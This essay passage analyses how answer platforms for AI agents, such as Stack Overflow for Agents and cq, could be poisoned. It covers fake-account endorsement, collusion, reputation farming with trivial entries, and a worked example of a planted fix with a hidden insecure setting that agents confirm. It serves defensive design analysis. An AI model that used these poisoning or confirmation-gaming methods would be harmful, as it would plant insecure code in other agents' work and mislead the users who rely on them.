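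AI agents complicate both tests and certification. Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes proposals to make people pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software, when they open an account. A site built for agents can't use a test designed to keep software out. "One person, one account" is also the wrong rule for such a site, because a programmer may have good reason to run fifty agents. The platform would do better to identify the person or company responsible for the agents and count that party once. The count of organisations in cq is an attempt at something like this.

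### Scores that rise when someone adds accounts

A site that can't prevent fake accounts can try to calculate reputation in a way that makes them useless. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that this is impossible for any symmetric score. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links between accounts, not on their names. Symmetric scores range from a plain count of votes to much more elaborate formulas.

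A simple attack shows why symmetry is the problem. The adversary creates one fake account for every real user, then makes the fakes endorse each other in the same pattern as the real users do. The most trusted person on the site now has a fake double in an identical position, and a symmetric formula must give both the same score even though no real user has endorsed the double.

To avoid this, the formula has to treat some account as special. Suppose that a platform starts from its own staff and lets trust flow outwards along endorsements, each of which can carry only a limited amount:

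- Staff → Amira (3) → Celia (2)
- Staff → Bruno (3) → Celia (2)
- Staff → Bruno (3) → Mallory (1)

Amira and Bruno have both endorsed Celia. Mallory, the adversary, has one weak endorsement from Bruno, for an answer that helped him. A user's trust score is the largest amount that can flow from the staff to that user. Celia can receive 2 through Amira and 2 through Bruno, so her score is 4. Mallory then opens ten fake accounts, which all endorse her.

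| Type of score | Celia | Mallory | Mallory with ten fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of endorsers | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Trust flowing from staff | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The fakes can't raise Mallory's trust score, because the staff's trust reaches her group only through Bruno's endorsement, which carries at most 1. However, if the platform calculates each account's score separately, every fake that Mallory endorses can also score 1, so her eleven accounts could cast eleven votes with a weight of 1 each. The platform can prevent this by calculating the flow to all voters on an answer together, so that Mallory's accounts have to share the trust from Bruno's endorsement.

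Cheng and Friedman describe a general family of scores based on paths and flows, and the conditions under which fake accounts can't improve them. Other designs offer weaker protection. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) let trust decay as it spreads from a starting account, which limits what an adversary gains from fake accounts but doesn't eliminate it. They call the result "Sybil tolerant".

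Choosing a starting point has drawbacks. The staff's friends and colleagues will tend to have high scores, while a brilliant newcomer whom nobody knows will have none. The method also helps only against fake endorsers. If Mallory posts a planted answer that works, twenty well-connected users may endorse it in good faith, and she will gain trust through all of them.

AI agents could make genuine endorsements much easier to collect. Mallory can have an agent answer questions all day and win endorsements from people it has helped. If the users are also agents, their endorsements may come from separate accounts but reflect the judgement of one model. The flow calculation would count them as separate routes from the staff to Mallory, which they are, but it can't account for the endorsers all missing the same problems.

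### Influence that starts near zero

Trust-flow scores depend on whom a user knows. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter instead depends on whether the user's past ratings were helpful. They first published it in 2007 and describe it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008).

The limiter protects one reader, or a group of readers who see the same recommendations. Suppose a site predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether its readers will find an answer useful. Each new rating changes the prediction. When the readers later give their own verdict, the site checks whether each change made the prediction more or less accurate.

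Each rater has a balance that starts tiny, rises when their ratings improve predictions and falls when they make predictions worse. Before counting a new rating, the limiter reduces its effect so that the damage it could do never exceeds the rater's balance.

In a simplified example, error is the squared difference between the prediction and the verdict, and every new account starts with a balance of 0.01. The prediction for an answer is 0.5, and a newcomer's rating would raise it to 0.8. If readers then found the answer useless, the error would rise from 0.25 to 0.64. That increase of 0.39 exceeds the newcomer's balance, so the limiter moves the prediction only to about 0.51.

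If readers find the answer useful, the error falls by about 0.01 and the newcomer's balance roughly doubles to 0.02. After six correct ratings of this kind, the balance is 0.41 and the seventh rating counts in full. If the first rating had been wrong, the newcomer would have lost the whole balance.

The starting balance is *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of fake accounts the site wants to withstand and *c* is the total damage it will accept from them. An account can never do more net damage than its starting balance, because anything beyond that has to come from improvements it has already made. All *n* accounts together can therefore do at most

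*n* × *c*/*n* = *c*

In the example, *c* could be 10 and *n* 1,000. This guarantee doesn't depend on how many honest raters there are. Raters who want more influence also have a reason to be accurate, because accuracy is the only way to get it.

This protection also makes the site mostly ignore honest newcomers' early ratings. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(*n*/*c*). In the example, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 1,000 would cut the starting balance to 0.001, and a newcomer would need ten correct ratings instead of six to reach full influence.

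They also proved that no system with the same guarantee can avoid a loss of this order. Someone guessing at random can look well informed for a while, so a system that is slow to trust guessers will also be slow to trust experts. A system meant to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would therefore have to ignore everyone.

This is fairly good news for sites that expect large numbers of AI accounts. The number of ratings needed to withstand more of them rises slowly, and six or ten isn't much to ask of a serious contributor. The limiter also gives the adversary little reason to open accounts that have nothing useful to contribute.

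The limiter counts damage as errors in predicting what readers will say, and readers will say that a well-made planted answer works. An account that recommended such an answer would therefore make the prediction more accurate and gain influence. If the readers are agents built on the same model, they may all approve it. The guarantee is useful against planted entries only if the final verdict comes from somebody who can recognise the harm, such as a security reviewer. Such people can check only a small share of entries.

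Resnick and Sami also note that the limiter counts a rating's immediate effect but not how it might distort predictions after later ratings arrive. They expect this to be a bigger problem for recommendation sites than for prediction markets, where people bet on future events, because an attacker can often work out how a recommendation site's formula will respond.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, a later paper, extends the idea of limited damage from recommendations to repeated decisions by people about whether to deal with one another. Its protocol limits the harm from each malicious or incompetent user, and the worst-case loss to each user doesn't depend on how many users there are. The guarantee applies to every group of honest users at once, even if the groups want different things. That would suit a programming site, where a hobbyist and a bank can reasonably disagree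 about whether an answer is good enough.

### Rewards for honest reports

An answer platform usually has to rely on users' reports, because it can't test every fix on every computer. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) studies how to reward people for reporting honestly when nobody can check the truth directly. The basic method pays a person according to how well their report agrees with someone else's.

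In their example, Alice hires a plumber called Bob and believes there is an 80% chance that he is good. Good plumbers do satisfactory work 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. Afterwards, a website asks her to report on his work and pays her only if her report matches one from another of Bob's customers. She earns $1.54 for a matching positive report and $2.62 for a matching negative one.

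If Bob does a good job, Alice becomes more confident in him and expects another customer to be satisfied with probability 0.87. If he does a bad job, that probability falls to 0.39. Her expected payments are based on the assumption that the other customer is honest.

| What Alice saw | She reports good work | She reports bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | $0.60 | $1.60 |

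Honesty is worth $1 more in either case. Negative reports have to pay more because they are less likely to find a match.

The scheme fails if the customers coordinate, because they can earn more by agreeing on what to report, regardless of how good Bob's plumbing is. Before she knows how the job will go, Alice can expect about $1.40 if everyone is honest. If all the customers agree to report good work, every report matches and each customer gets $1.54. If they all agree to report bad work, each gets $2.62.

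Jurca and Faltings propose comparing each report with at least four others, and paying most when all but one of them agree. Even good plumbers occasionally do a bad job, so a set of honest reports will often contain an exception. Colluders who always give the same report never produce one, so they miss the highest payment. More sophisticated colluders could arrange for one of them to disagree, so the researchers consider separately how many people collude, whether they can plan different reports and whether they can pay each other. A computer then searches for payments that still make honesty the better choice. No such payments exist when one party controls every account, and a seller of fake confirmations would try to create that situation on a page with little activity.

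The payments also don't account for what an adversary gains by lying. Honesty earns Alice an extra dollar, but the adversary in the earlier example makes $5 every time someone adopts the planted answer. A platform could raise the payments, but that would also make collusion more rewarding. A programming site would probably use points instead of money, so a group that colluded successfully would earn the privileges that come with them.

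Jurca and Faltings expected automated agents to suit these schemes, because their developers can program them to maximise rewards. But the scheme needs a reporter who sees a problem to expect that others will see it too. Suppose one agent notices that a fix switches off a security check, and knows that 95% of the other agents run a model that misses this. Under Alice's payments, an honest warning would earn

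0.05 × $2.62 ≈ $0.13

while reporting that the fix is fine would earn 0.95 × $1.54, or about $1.46. The best-informed agent would lose money by telling the truth, even though nobody had colluded.

The model also assumes that quality stays the same, so later customers judge the same thing as earlier ones. A planted answer breaks that assumption if its linked script changes after approval.

### Giving more weight to raters with a good record

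Community Notes, on the social network X, is one of the few large systems whose ratings and ranking formula are public. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. The site shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which makes it harder for one political side to get its notes shown.

In April 2026, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, proposed giving more weight to raters who had judged notes well in the past. The standard model describes rater *i*'s rating of note *j* as

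rating = *μ* + *α*ᵢ + *β*ⱼ + *γ*ᵢ*δ*ⱼ + noise

Here *μ* is the average rating and *α*ᵢ adjusts for generous or harsh raters. The product *γ*ᵢ*δ*ⱼ measures how closely the rater and the note align politically. The remaining term, *β*ⱼ, is the model's estimate of the note's quality. A note that only one side likes gets a large political term and a low *β*ⱼ.

The new model replaces *β*ⱼ with *ρ*ᵢ*β*ⱼ, where *ρ*ᵢ measures how strongly a rater's judgements follow quality after accounting for their politics and general generosity. The model then uses *ρ*ᵢ to weight that rater when estimating the quality of other notes. It has no labels showing which notes are good, so it estimates quality from everyone's ratings, measures how well each rater's judgements follow that estimate, and repeats with the new weights.

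An agent answer platform should avoid the simpler method of trusting raters whose behaviour is easy to predict. Goyal and colleagues found that this method rewards extreme partisans and people who mark every note helpful, because both are very predictable. An agent that confirmed every answer it used would be just as predictable.

The researchers tested the new model on 45 million ratings by 412,381 people from the six months before the 2024 American election. Ability to follow quality was fairly stable among active raters. Estimates of it from two halves of each person's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. A short record is therefore weak evidence of how well somebody judges notes.

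The new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy on popular notes. That test measured accuracy against each model's own later estimates, so a consistently wrong model could still do well. Another test used artificial ratings of notes whose quality was known. When half of the raters ignored quality, the new model's error was 0.204, compared with 0.324 for the standard model.

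### Simulated attacks on Community Notes

Goyal and colleagues first simulated careless and partisan rating by replacing the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 active raters. A third voted by political side, a third voted at random and a third marked everything helpful. With 1,000 altered raters, their average weight fell to 0.48, while honest raters averaged 1.00. A randomly chosen altered rater had a lower weight than a randomly chosen honest one about 96% of the time. The weighting therefore worked well in this test against people who behave badly all the time.

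The other simulation was closer to a planned attack. The researchers formed 100 groups of raters with similar politics, each of whom had already rated at least 50 notes, and had them give the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. Each group attacked as many notes as it had members. The table shows the average squared change in the estimated quality of the attacked notes.

| Raters in each group | Standard model | Quality-weighted model | Reduction |
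|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

These reductions look larger than they are, because the measure squares each change. In the best case, with groups of 40, the typical change in a note's score fell by

1 − √(0.144 / 0.235) ≈ 22%

The protection was weakest against the smallest groups. A likely reason is that their members each added only ten dishonest ratings to a record of at least 50 real ones, which left each member's weight almost unchanged. An adversary promoting a single planted answer would need even fewer dishonest ratings from each account. The simulated groups were trying to suppress good notes, and the paper doesn't report results for groups trying to promote bad ones.

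New raters start with a weight of 1, as in the standard model, and lose influence only after they judge poorly. A fake account can therefore vote at normal strength on its first day. Goyal and colleagues mention starting everyone at zero instead, which would resist manipulation better but take longer to reach a verdict on a new note. The influence limiter starts new raters close to zero, and an answer platform where harmful code is a risk should probably do the same.

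### Building reputation in order to spend it

Goyal and colleagues admit that an adversary could rate honestly on many notes, gain a high weight and then use it on a few targets. Their formula shows how little this would cost in reputation. Ignoring a small correction, a rater's weight is

*ρ* = Σ*dβ* / Σ*β*²

where the sums run over the notes they rated, and *d* is what remains of each rating after the model has removed politics and generosity. Suppose that every note has a quality of either 1 or −1, and that an account rates 200 of them perfectly. Its weight is 1. It then gives dishonest ratings to five notes, with *d* pointing the wrong way each time. Its weight becomes

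(200 − 5) / 205 ≈ 0.95

The account has lost 5% of its influence and can continue. Goyal and colleagues suggest giving recent ratings more weight. If only the last 50 ratings counted, the account's weight would fall to (45 − 5) / 50, or 0.80. That is better but would hardly stop the attack. Either way, the weight falls after readers have seen the results of the dishonest votes.

The influence limiter is stricter, because the harm an account does can't exceed the good it has already done by more than its tiny starting balance. But it measures good and harm in the same units, so an account could build up its balance by judging answers about date formats and then use it on an answer that steals passwords. A platform could weight errors by their potential harm, so that recommending a script with access to private files used up far more influence than recommending a formatting tip. It could also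 keep separate balances for separate subjects, which Stack Overflow's points system doesn't do.

How much any of this deters manipulation depends on the price of honest work. If a person needs 20 minutes to write an answer and values their time at $15 an hour, the eighty or so answers needed for Stack Overflow's editing privilege cost $400. Suppose an AI agent can write an answer for 25 cents, but only one in five earns both an acceptance and an upvote. The agent would have to write 400 answers, which would cost $100. These prices are invented, and the agent's could fall much further. The person would also have to repeat the work for a second account, whereas agents can build up a hundred accounts at the same time.

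Making contributors wait is also a weaker defence than it used to be. Jia Tan had to pose as a legitimate contributor for more than two years before planting the XZ Utils backdoor. A program can now do that work, which spares the attacker the tedium, although the attacker still has to wait for the money.

The platform still gets eighty useful answers from the adversary. If the most harm an account can do is smaller than the value of the work needed to earn its privileges, the adversary has made a bad trade and everyone else is better off. This suggests limiting what any one account can do, however good its record. For example, a user with a perfect history might still need someone else's approval to change the code in a popular answer. The approver would have to have no connection to the user, which brings back Douceur's problem of telling people apart.

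### When many accounts share one opinion

Approvals from accounts that all run the same model may add little evidence, even if each account has a different honest owner. Goyal and colleagues' mathematical argument for weighting raters assumes that raters make independent errors, which is even less likely for copies of one program than for human reviewers.

A standard formula from statistics shows the effect. If each pair of raters has errors with a correlation of *k*, then *n* raters are worth only as much as

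*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*k*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred agents are worth about two independent raters, and a million agents are still worth only two. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred are worth about nine. A page that reports "100 confirmations" could therefore contain very little evidence.

Weighting raters by their record may make this worse. If most raters share a mistake, the model will treat it as the truth and reduce the weight of anyone who disagrees. Goyal and colleagues expect an expert who spots a hidden flaw to regain influence once other raters learn about it and change their ratings. For that to happen, someone has to explain the flaw and the other raters have to return to update their ratings. An agent that has fixed its user's error and moved on has little reason to do either.

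The part of the Community Notes model that captures political differences might be useful on a platform for agents. It looks for the division that best explains why raters disagree, which among agents could be the language model they run. An answer would then need support from agents built on different language models, which would help with flaws that only one of those models misses. Nobody has tested this. It would not help with flaws that all the models miss, and in their selected tests, Park and colleagues found that models from three companies all adopted the false claims.

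Before relying on confirmations, a platform could test how often agents make the same mistakes. It could give agents a private set of answers, some with known flaws, and record which agents approved which flawed answers. If agents with different owners but the same model nearly always made the same mistakes, the platform could count their confirmations as one.

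## How answer platforms for AI agents decide what to trust

Two answer platforms for AI agents appeared in 2026: Stack Overflow for Agents and cq, which is made by Mozilla.ai, a company mostly owned by the foundation behind the Firefox browser. Both have had to decide how much weight to give a confirmation. Nearly everything public about them comes from announcements and design documents. These are good evidence of what the designers intend, but they can't show that a safeguard works, and some describe safeguards that nobody has built yet.

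### Posts and reputation on Stack Overflow for Agents

Stack Overflow for Agents opened as a beta on 10 June 2026. Agents use it through an API, an interface for programs. They are supposed to search it before tackling an unfamiliar problem and to post only if the search finds no solution.

An agent can write three types of post. A Question describes an unsolved problem and what the agent has already tried. A TIL ("today I learned") records how an agent tracked down a fault, including failed attempts and the cause. A Blueprint describes a design that suits many similar systems, such as a way to retry failed payments without charging anyone twice. Stack Overflow sets the highest standard for Blueprints, because a bad one could mislead every agent that builds that kind of system. Blueprints are also the hardest posts to confirm. An agent can often try a TIL's fix in a minute, but a flaw in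 a design may not show until the system has thousands of customers.

Agents on Stack Overflow's platform earn reputation by verifying what others have posted, whereas people on the main site earn it mostly by posting. After trying a fix, an agent reports whether it worked as written, worked with changes or did not work. According to *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, an independent blog post, the platform gives these reports more weight than votes. Rewarding verification removes one reason to flood the site with posts, but it creates a reason to flood it with verifications, and the easiest report to write is that the fix worked. The platform's announcement doesn't say whether an agent loses reputation if a post it verified turns out to be harmful.

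The platform doesn't mark any answer as accepted. According to its announcement, it aims to "surface consensus, not a single canonical answer", so readers see several attempts with their votes, replies and reports. An adversary therefore can't control a page by persuading one asker to accept an answer. But in the same announcement, the platform also promises "canonical knowledge" and describes an agent that finds the validated answer and continues its work. Most agents will probably behave like that, in which case the post with the most support becomes the accepted answer in practice.

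Every agent has an owner with a Stack Overflow account, and the agent's record affects the owner's reputation. This gives the platform somebody to hold responsible, but it is weaker evidence of the owner's judgement. The announcement's example is an agent called JonnyFive, owned by Prashanth Chandrasekar, the company's chief executive. His profile shows 101 points, and the main site has traditionally required more than that to cast a downvote.

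Holding owners responsible for what their agents confirm is difficult when an honest owner's agent is fooled into confirming a planted entry. If the platform penalises the owner, people may stop letting their agents confirm anything. If it doesn't, an adversary who used fake accounts to confirm the entry can claim to have made the same mistake.

The announcement gives no limit on how many reports an agent may send in a day and no procedure for removing a dangerous post. The volunteers who do this work on the main site may not want to help. According to the blog post, the launch notice on Stack Overflow's discussion site had a score of −48, and all twelve replies were critical. In one reply, a user pointed out that the company's terms of service banned AI agents from using the platform.

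Users also complained that the new posts don't carry the open licence that covers the main site. Researchers have measured insecure answers and voting rings by studying public copies of Stack Overflow's data. Without similar copies of the agent platform's data, outsiders would have to rely on the company's account of how well the platform works.

### Who approves an agent's draft

Stack Overflow publishes a skill file, a set of instructions that an agent reads before using the platform. One instruction is to show each draft to the agent's human before publishing it. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) reports a stricter requirement, that a human review and approve the draft before publication. Neither source describes anything that would stop an agent from publishing a draft no human had seen.

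The agent contacts the platform directly, using a secret token that identifies its owner. Unless the owner has to log in separately and approve the draft, the platform receives the same request whether or not a person has read the draft. Most honest agents will probably follow the instruction most of the time, but an adversary can use a program that ignores it.

Strictly enforcing owner approval wouldn't solve this, because the adversary owns the agent and would approve the draft. Approval mainly protects against an honest user's agent publishing something foolish, and automation bias weakens even that protection.

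On cq exchange, Mozilla.ai's hosted version of cq, users review entries in a web browser after signing in with a GitHub or Google account. The command-line tool does everything except reviews, according to Mozilla.ai's launch post, *cq exchange*. An agent with only the tool and an access key therefore can't approve its own entry, although one that controls its user's browser might be able to. This is better than an instruction in a file, but owners still approve their own agents' work.

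### How cq is meant to share knowledge

The plan for cq comes from *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, a draft by a Mozilla.ai engineer (Wilson, 2026). Wilson proposes that agents exchange knowledge units, short entries that each contain one lesson. A unit has a summary, a fuller explanation, a recommended action, tags for finding it, and a record of who proposed and approved it. The sample unit is a warning that a payment service reports some errors misleadingly. It shows 847 confirmations from 312 organisations and a confidence of 0.94. These numbers are illustrative, since the public store described in the draft didn't exist.

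Units move through three tiers. A new one starts in a local store on one user's computer. If it proves useful, a reviewer can promote it to an organisation's shared store, and another reviewer can then promote it to a public collection called the global commons. A person has to approve each promotion, and nobody may review their own contribution.

The local tier has the least protection, because a unit enters it as soon as the agent proposes it. An agent might read a planted answer on a website, save the advice as a lesson, and retrieve it from its own store a week later. Keeping the store private limits how far the damage spreads but doesn't protect the store's owner. Ahn and Chang's experiments showed that false claims saved in memory can mislead agents.

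Promotion copies a unit rather than moving it, so a company's own copy stays in use even if the public reviewers reject the unit and send back a reason. This makes sense for a tip that is correct but too specialised for everyone else. It makes less sense if the reviewers have found a security flaw, because the company would keep using the flawed unit until somebody there read the reason and acted on it.

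Reviewers can also combine several nominations into one general lesson. This lesson may be more useful than any of the originals, but it is new text that no agent has tried. If the originals' confirmations carried over, it would appear to have been tested when it had not.

Under the sample unit's policy, confidence begins to fall after 90 days without a new confirmation. This should clear out advice about software that has since changed, but it would do little against a planted unit that works, because honest agents would keep confirming it. Even if few agents used the unit, an adversary could keep its confidence from falling with about four well-timed confirmations a year, unless cq required each one to come from somebody new.

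The design also takes into account who is confirming. According to *Architecture*, Mozilla.ai's description of the system, three agents from three organisations carry more weight than 800 agents from two. Each confirmation also records the family of language model behind it, so a reader can see whether all the support comes from copies of one model. Both measures address the problem of many accounts sharing one opinion, but their value depends on checks that the documents don't specify. If anyone with a web domain counts as an organisation, an adversary can create ten organisations almost as easily as ten accounts. If agents report their own model family, an adversary can report a different one each time.

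*Architecture* also states that every unit receives the same scrutiny regardless of its contributor's history. This is a good rule that might have helped with XZ Utils, where people had stopped checking Jia Tan's work closely. Wilson's draft partly undoes it by letting experienced contributors become reviewers, first for an organisation's store and later for the commons. A patient adversary could therefore eventually become a reviewer, even though their own contributions would not get an easier review.

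### Individuals and deposits

People who don't work for an organisation can nominate a local unit straight to the commons. Wilson calls this path lighter because individuals are less likely to be handling a company's confidential data. That is a good reason to skip a check for leaks, but not a check for sabotage. An adversary would choose this path because it has one fewer reviewer, claiming to be an individual if necessary. Both paths end with the same final review, so in practice the lighter path removes one chance to notice a problem.

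Some related systems ask contributors to stake money, which they lose if their contribution turns out to be bad. Wilson objects that this lets rich contributors "pay to pollute". A company that wanted every agent to use its product could treat lost stakes as an advertising cost. He would therefore give a stake less weight than independent confirmations and human review.

The invented attack in the previous section's cost table made a profit of $800 and had a 50% chance of detection. The adversary would have to stake another $1,600 to cancel that profit, and few people would put down that much to share a bug fix.

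Wilson also suggests making it easy to confirm a unit and hard to introduce one. This would hinder someone planting hundreds of units, but would hardly affect someone who plants a single unit and fakes its confirmations.

### What Mozilla.ai has built

Much of this design has not been implemented. An independent code review titled *cq* compared one version of the software with its documentation. The table combines the review's findings with information from the cq exchange launch post. Mozilla.ai may have added features since these sources were published.

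| Part of cq | State |
|---|---|
| Saving, confirming and flagging units on one computer | Running |
| Team server that hides units until a person approves them | Running |
| Private stores on cq exchange | Running |
| Global commons | Open for reading, but only Mozilla.ai can add units |
| Nominations to the commons by outsiders | Under construction |
| Organisations' shared stores on cq exchange | Planned |
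| Automatic safety checks, verified identity, weighting by organisation or model | In the design, but not at work in the code reviewed |

The closed commons is cq's strongest protection at present, because outsiders can't submit public units. This also means cq exchange offers no evidence yet about how its public review would work against an adversary.

The code that calculates confidence is much simpler than the design. A new unit starts at 0.5. Each confirmation adds 0.1, and each flag (a report that the unit is wrong or out of date) subtracts 0.15. Five confirmations would take a new unit to 1.0.

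Because a flag subtracts only one and a half times as much as a confirmation adds, a unit can keep its score even when 40% of reports are flags:

0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0

A hidden weakness would attract far fewer flags than that. If 3% of agents noticed it and the rest confirmed the unit, the average report would raise its confidence by

0.97 × 0.1 − 0.03 × 0.15 ≈ 0.093

which is almost as much as if nobody had noticed anything.

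The software ranks search results by multiplying each unit's relevance by its confidence score. A new, honest unit that matches a query perfectly has a relevance of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.5, so it would score 0.5. A planted unit with five confirmations would outrank it even with a relevance of 0.6. The adversary also chooses the planted unit's tags, which help determine its relevance.

A sample search result on Mozilla.ai's page *Shared Knowledge for AI Coding Agents* shows a score of "70%" beside a tip about typing commands. Under the rule in the reviewed code, this score could just mean that two agents had confirmed the tip, but an agent could easily misread it as a 70% chance that the tip is right.

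### The VIBE checklist

Mozilla.ai has also added VIBE, a checklist by the designer Lauren Mushro. The name stands for vulnerability, intention versus impact, bias and blind spots, and edge cases. When a user asks cq to find lessons in a coding session, the software checks each proposed unit against these categories before showing it. It classes the unit as clean, a soft concern or a hard finding. A soft concern comes with a one-line reason, and a hard finding comes with a rewritten version. The user makes the final decision.

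VIBE mainly addresses leaks and oversights. In one example from *First Line of Defense for cq*, Mozilla.ai's post about the checklist, a unit reveals the address of a company's internal server. In another, which is more relevant to content backdoors, an agent speeds up a program by deleting a loop that seems redundant but was checking data for attacks. If VIBE made a developer notice the missing check before sharing the fix, it would prevent an honest mistake from spreading.

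According to the post, people should judge for themselves vulnerability and the gap between intention and impact, yet the software gives a verdict on all four categories before the person sees the unit. A user who reads "clean" may check the unit less carefully. Mozilla.ai acknowledges that the checklist can't eliminate automation bias and that developers facing a deadline may approve units without reading them properly. It also says VIBE doesn't replace automatic checks on the server.

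VIBE is poorly placed to stop a deliberate attack because it runs on the contributor's side, where an adversary can ignore its findings or avoid using it. A reviewer on the receiving side could use the same questions, but the code review experiment by Braz and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding a checklist to a plain instruction to look for security problems.

### Trust built from trivial entries

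Wilson, posting as peteski22, introduced cq on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, in March 2026. His post, *Show HN*, gave an example of the system working. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept using outdated versions of some GitHub components because newer ones were released after its model was trained. Wilson pointed this out, and the agent saved a unit about it. Later, an agent using an OpenAI model found the unit while working on a different project, looked up the current versions and confirmed that the advice had helped.

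This is one demonstration by the system's developer, but the unit's advice was useful because it directed the agent to GitHub, which holds the correct information, instead of relying on a version number in the unit. Platforms could encourage more advice like this, since an agent that checks the official source may discover that the entry is wrong.

A commenter called raphman asked what would happen if a bot told everyone to download a new version of some program from a malicious site. He argued that it is reasonable to trust an old account with thousands of good posts on the original Stack Overflow, because few people would spend years building one for an attack. A network of bots could build an equivalent reputation quickly by submitting trivial knowledge units. An agent might then find hundreds of well-regarded agents recommending a command that deletes all its user's files.

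The objection is a good one, but that particular command would be a poor choice for an adversary, because the first agent to run it would probably be unable to send a favourable report. An adversary would gain more by using the same trick to promote an answer with a hidden weakness. Trivial entries also work well for building reputation because they are true. A platform can't fairly penalise a bot for stating that a common command lists the files in a folder, so it would have to give such entries little or no credit.

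Nobody from Mozilla.ai replied to this objection in the thread. Wilson's opening post partly answers it by saying that a person has to approve each unit before a team's other agents can see it. According to a summary by the events company WeAreDevelopers, a later talk about cq again proposed combining automatic checks with human review to protect against poisoning.

Human review resolves the simplest version of the objection. If reputation doesn't affect whether a reviewer approves a unit, a thousand trivial entries won't help the next one get approved. But each trivial entry takes up a reviewer's time. Another commenter asked whether cq would limit how many units each contributor could propose, and got no reply either. Wilson's draft does propose flagging contributors who submit an unusual number of units on one subject.

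### One planted entry on both platforms

Suppose an update to a popular program for uploading files causes an "access denied" error. Mallory, the adversary from the trust-flow example, works out a fix that changes two settings. The first makes uploads work again. The second is unnecessary and lets anyone who knows an uploaded file's address read it.

On Stack Overflow for Agents, Mallory registers an agent under her own account. The agent earns some reputation by verifying simple posts for a few weeks. She then approves its TIL about the upload error. Other agents search for the error, apply both settings and find that uploads work. Most of them report that the fix worked as written.

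The useful reports come from agents that changed the fix and found that it still worked. If 100 agents try the fix, perhaps five will leave out the second setting and discover that uploads work without it. A count of 100 successes would hide this discovery, but if the platform shows what those five agents changed, a careful reader can see that the setting is unnecessary and ask why it is there. Stack Overflow intends agents to report what they had to change, but it doesn't explain in its announcement how the platform would display this information.

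On cq exchange as launched, Mallory can save the unit in her private store, where it will mislead only her own agents. If she worked for a company that ran its own cq server, she could propose the unit there, but her colleagues' agents wouldn't see it until a reviewer approved it. That reviewer has the best chance of stopping the attack because nobody has used the fix yet, so its popularity can't influence the decision.

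If Mozilla.ai opens the commons as planned, Mallory would probably nominate the unit as an individual. An automatic check for prompt injection or personal data would find nothing. The final reviewer would see a short, plausible fix for a real error. Wilson acknowledges that reviewers can judge only whether a unit looks correct, general and safe, since they can't recreate the conditions in which an agent tried it. A reviewer who knew about file storage might still question the second setting. If the reviewer approved the unit, honest agents from many organisations, running many different models, would confirm the fix. The planned diversity checks would then make it look even more reliable.

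The main difference is that cq's design relies on reviewing entries before others use them, while Stack Overflow for Agents relies more on reports afterwards. Advance review delays honest contributors' answers, which agents need most in the hours after an update breaks something. But if a harmful entry is caught only through later reports, some users will already have uploaded their files.

### What a confirmation proves

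A confirmation doesn't prove that anyone ran the code, because a program can send one without running it. An honest agent may also believe it has tested a fix when it hasn't. Asking for a log of the test wouldn't help much, because a language model can write a convincing log.

Better evidence would come from a system the agent doesn't control. Many companies already use a separate service to build and test each new version of their software, and that service could send a signed record of the result. But companies may not want to reveal that much about their projects. Wilson suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a claim without revealing the details behind it, might eventually let an agent show that it had solved a problem without naming the company or the data involved. The plan would be hard to apply to a claim as loosely defined as "the fix worked".

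Even proof that the code had run wouldn't reveal Mallory's second setting. Another Hacker News commenter, popey, complained that confirmations are taken to mean the advice is correct, when they only mean "an agent used this and didn't obviously break". He works for Tessl, a company that promotes its own approach to testing, but his point is sound. An agent confirms that it finished its task, and it has no reason to check whether a stranger can now read the files.

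A confirmation should also stop counting if the entry changes. On the main Stack Overflow site, an edited answer keeps its votes, and the announcement of the agent platform doesn't cover what happens to verifications. cq is less exposed to this problem because the tools in the reviewed code let agents propose, confirm and flag units but not edit them. A correction would normally be a new unit with its own confidence score. But in the wider design, reviewers may edit a unit when they promote it, and the sample unit has a single total for confirmations and doesn't record which wording each agent tried.

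### Signed authorship

One reply to raphman's objection suggested that authors sign their knowledge units. To sign a text digitally, an author uses a secret key to produce a code for that text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. Signatures would stop a bot from posting under a respected author's name if the author kept the key safe.

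A signature can't show that the text is safe or that its author is honest, because an attacker like Mallory would sign her fix too. Jia Tan had real authority to publish XZ Utils, so proof that a release came from Jia Tan would have reassured people without showing that the release was safe.

Readers also have to decide whose signatures to trust. The commenter proposed starting with a list of trusted organisations, much as web browsers do for websites, and paying security companies to audit answers. Another recommended calculating trust separately for each user, based on their position in a network of endorsements. Cheng and Friedman showed that this makes fake endorsers much less useful. But a third commenter pointed out that an adversary could run helpful agents, collect real endorsements and only later link to something malicious. The reply listed letting old trust fade, withdrawing trust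 and looking for unusual behaviour as standard remedies, but all three act mostly after an agent has begun to misbehave.

Signing would be most useful after an attack. If investigators found Mallory's upload fix, they could quickly find everything else she had signed. They could also tell whether someone had altered an entry after its author published it.

### Confirmations for one version

A platform could attach each confirmation to a hash of the exact text the agent used. If the author edited the entry, its old confirmations would remain visible but would no longer count towards the new version. A page might then show "80 confirmations, 2 since the last edit". An adversary could no longer collect confirmations for a harmless fix and then use them to support a harmful edit.

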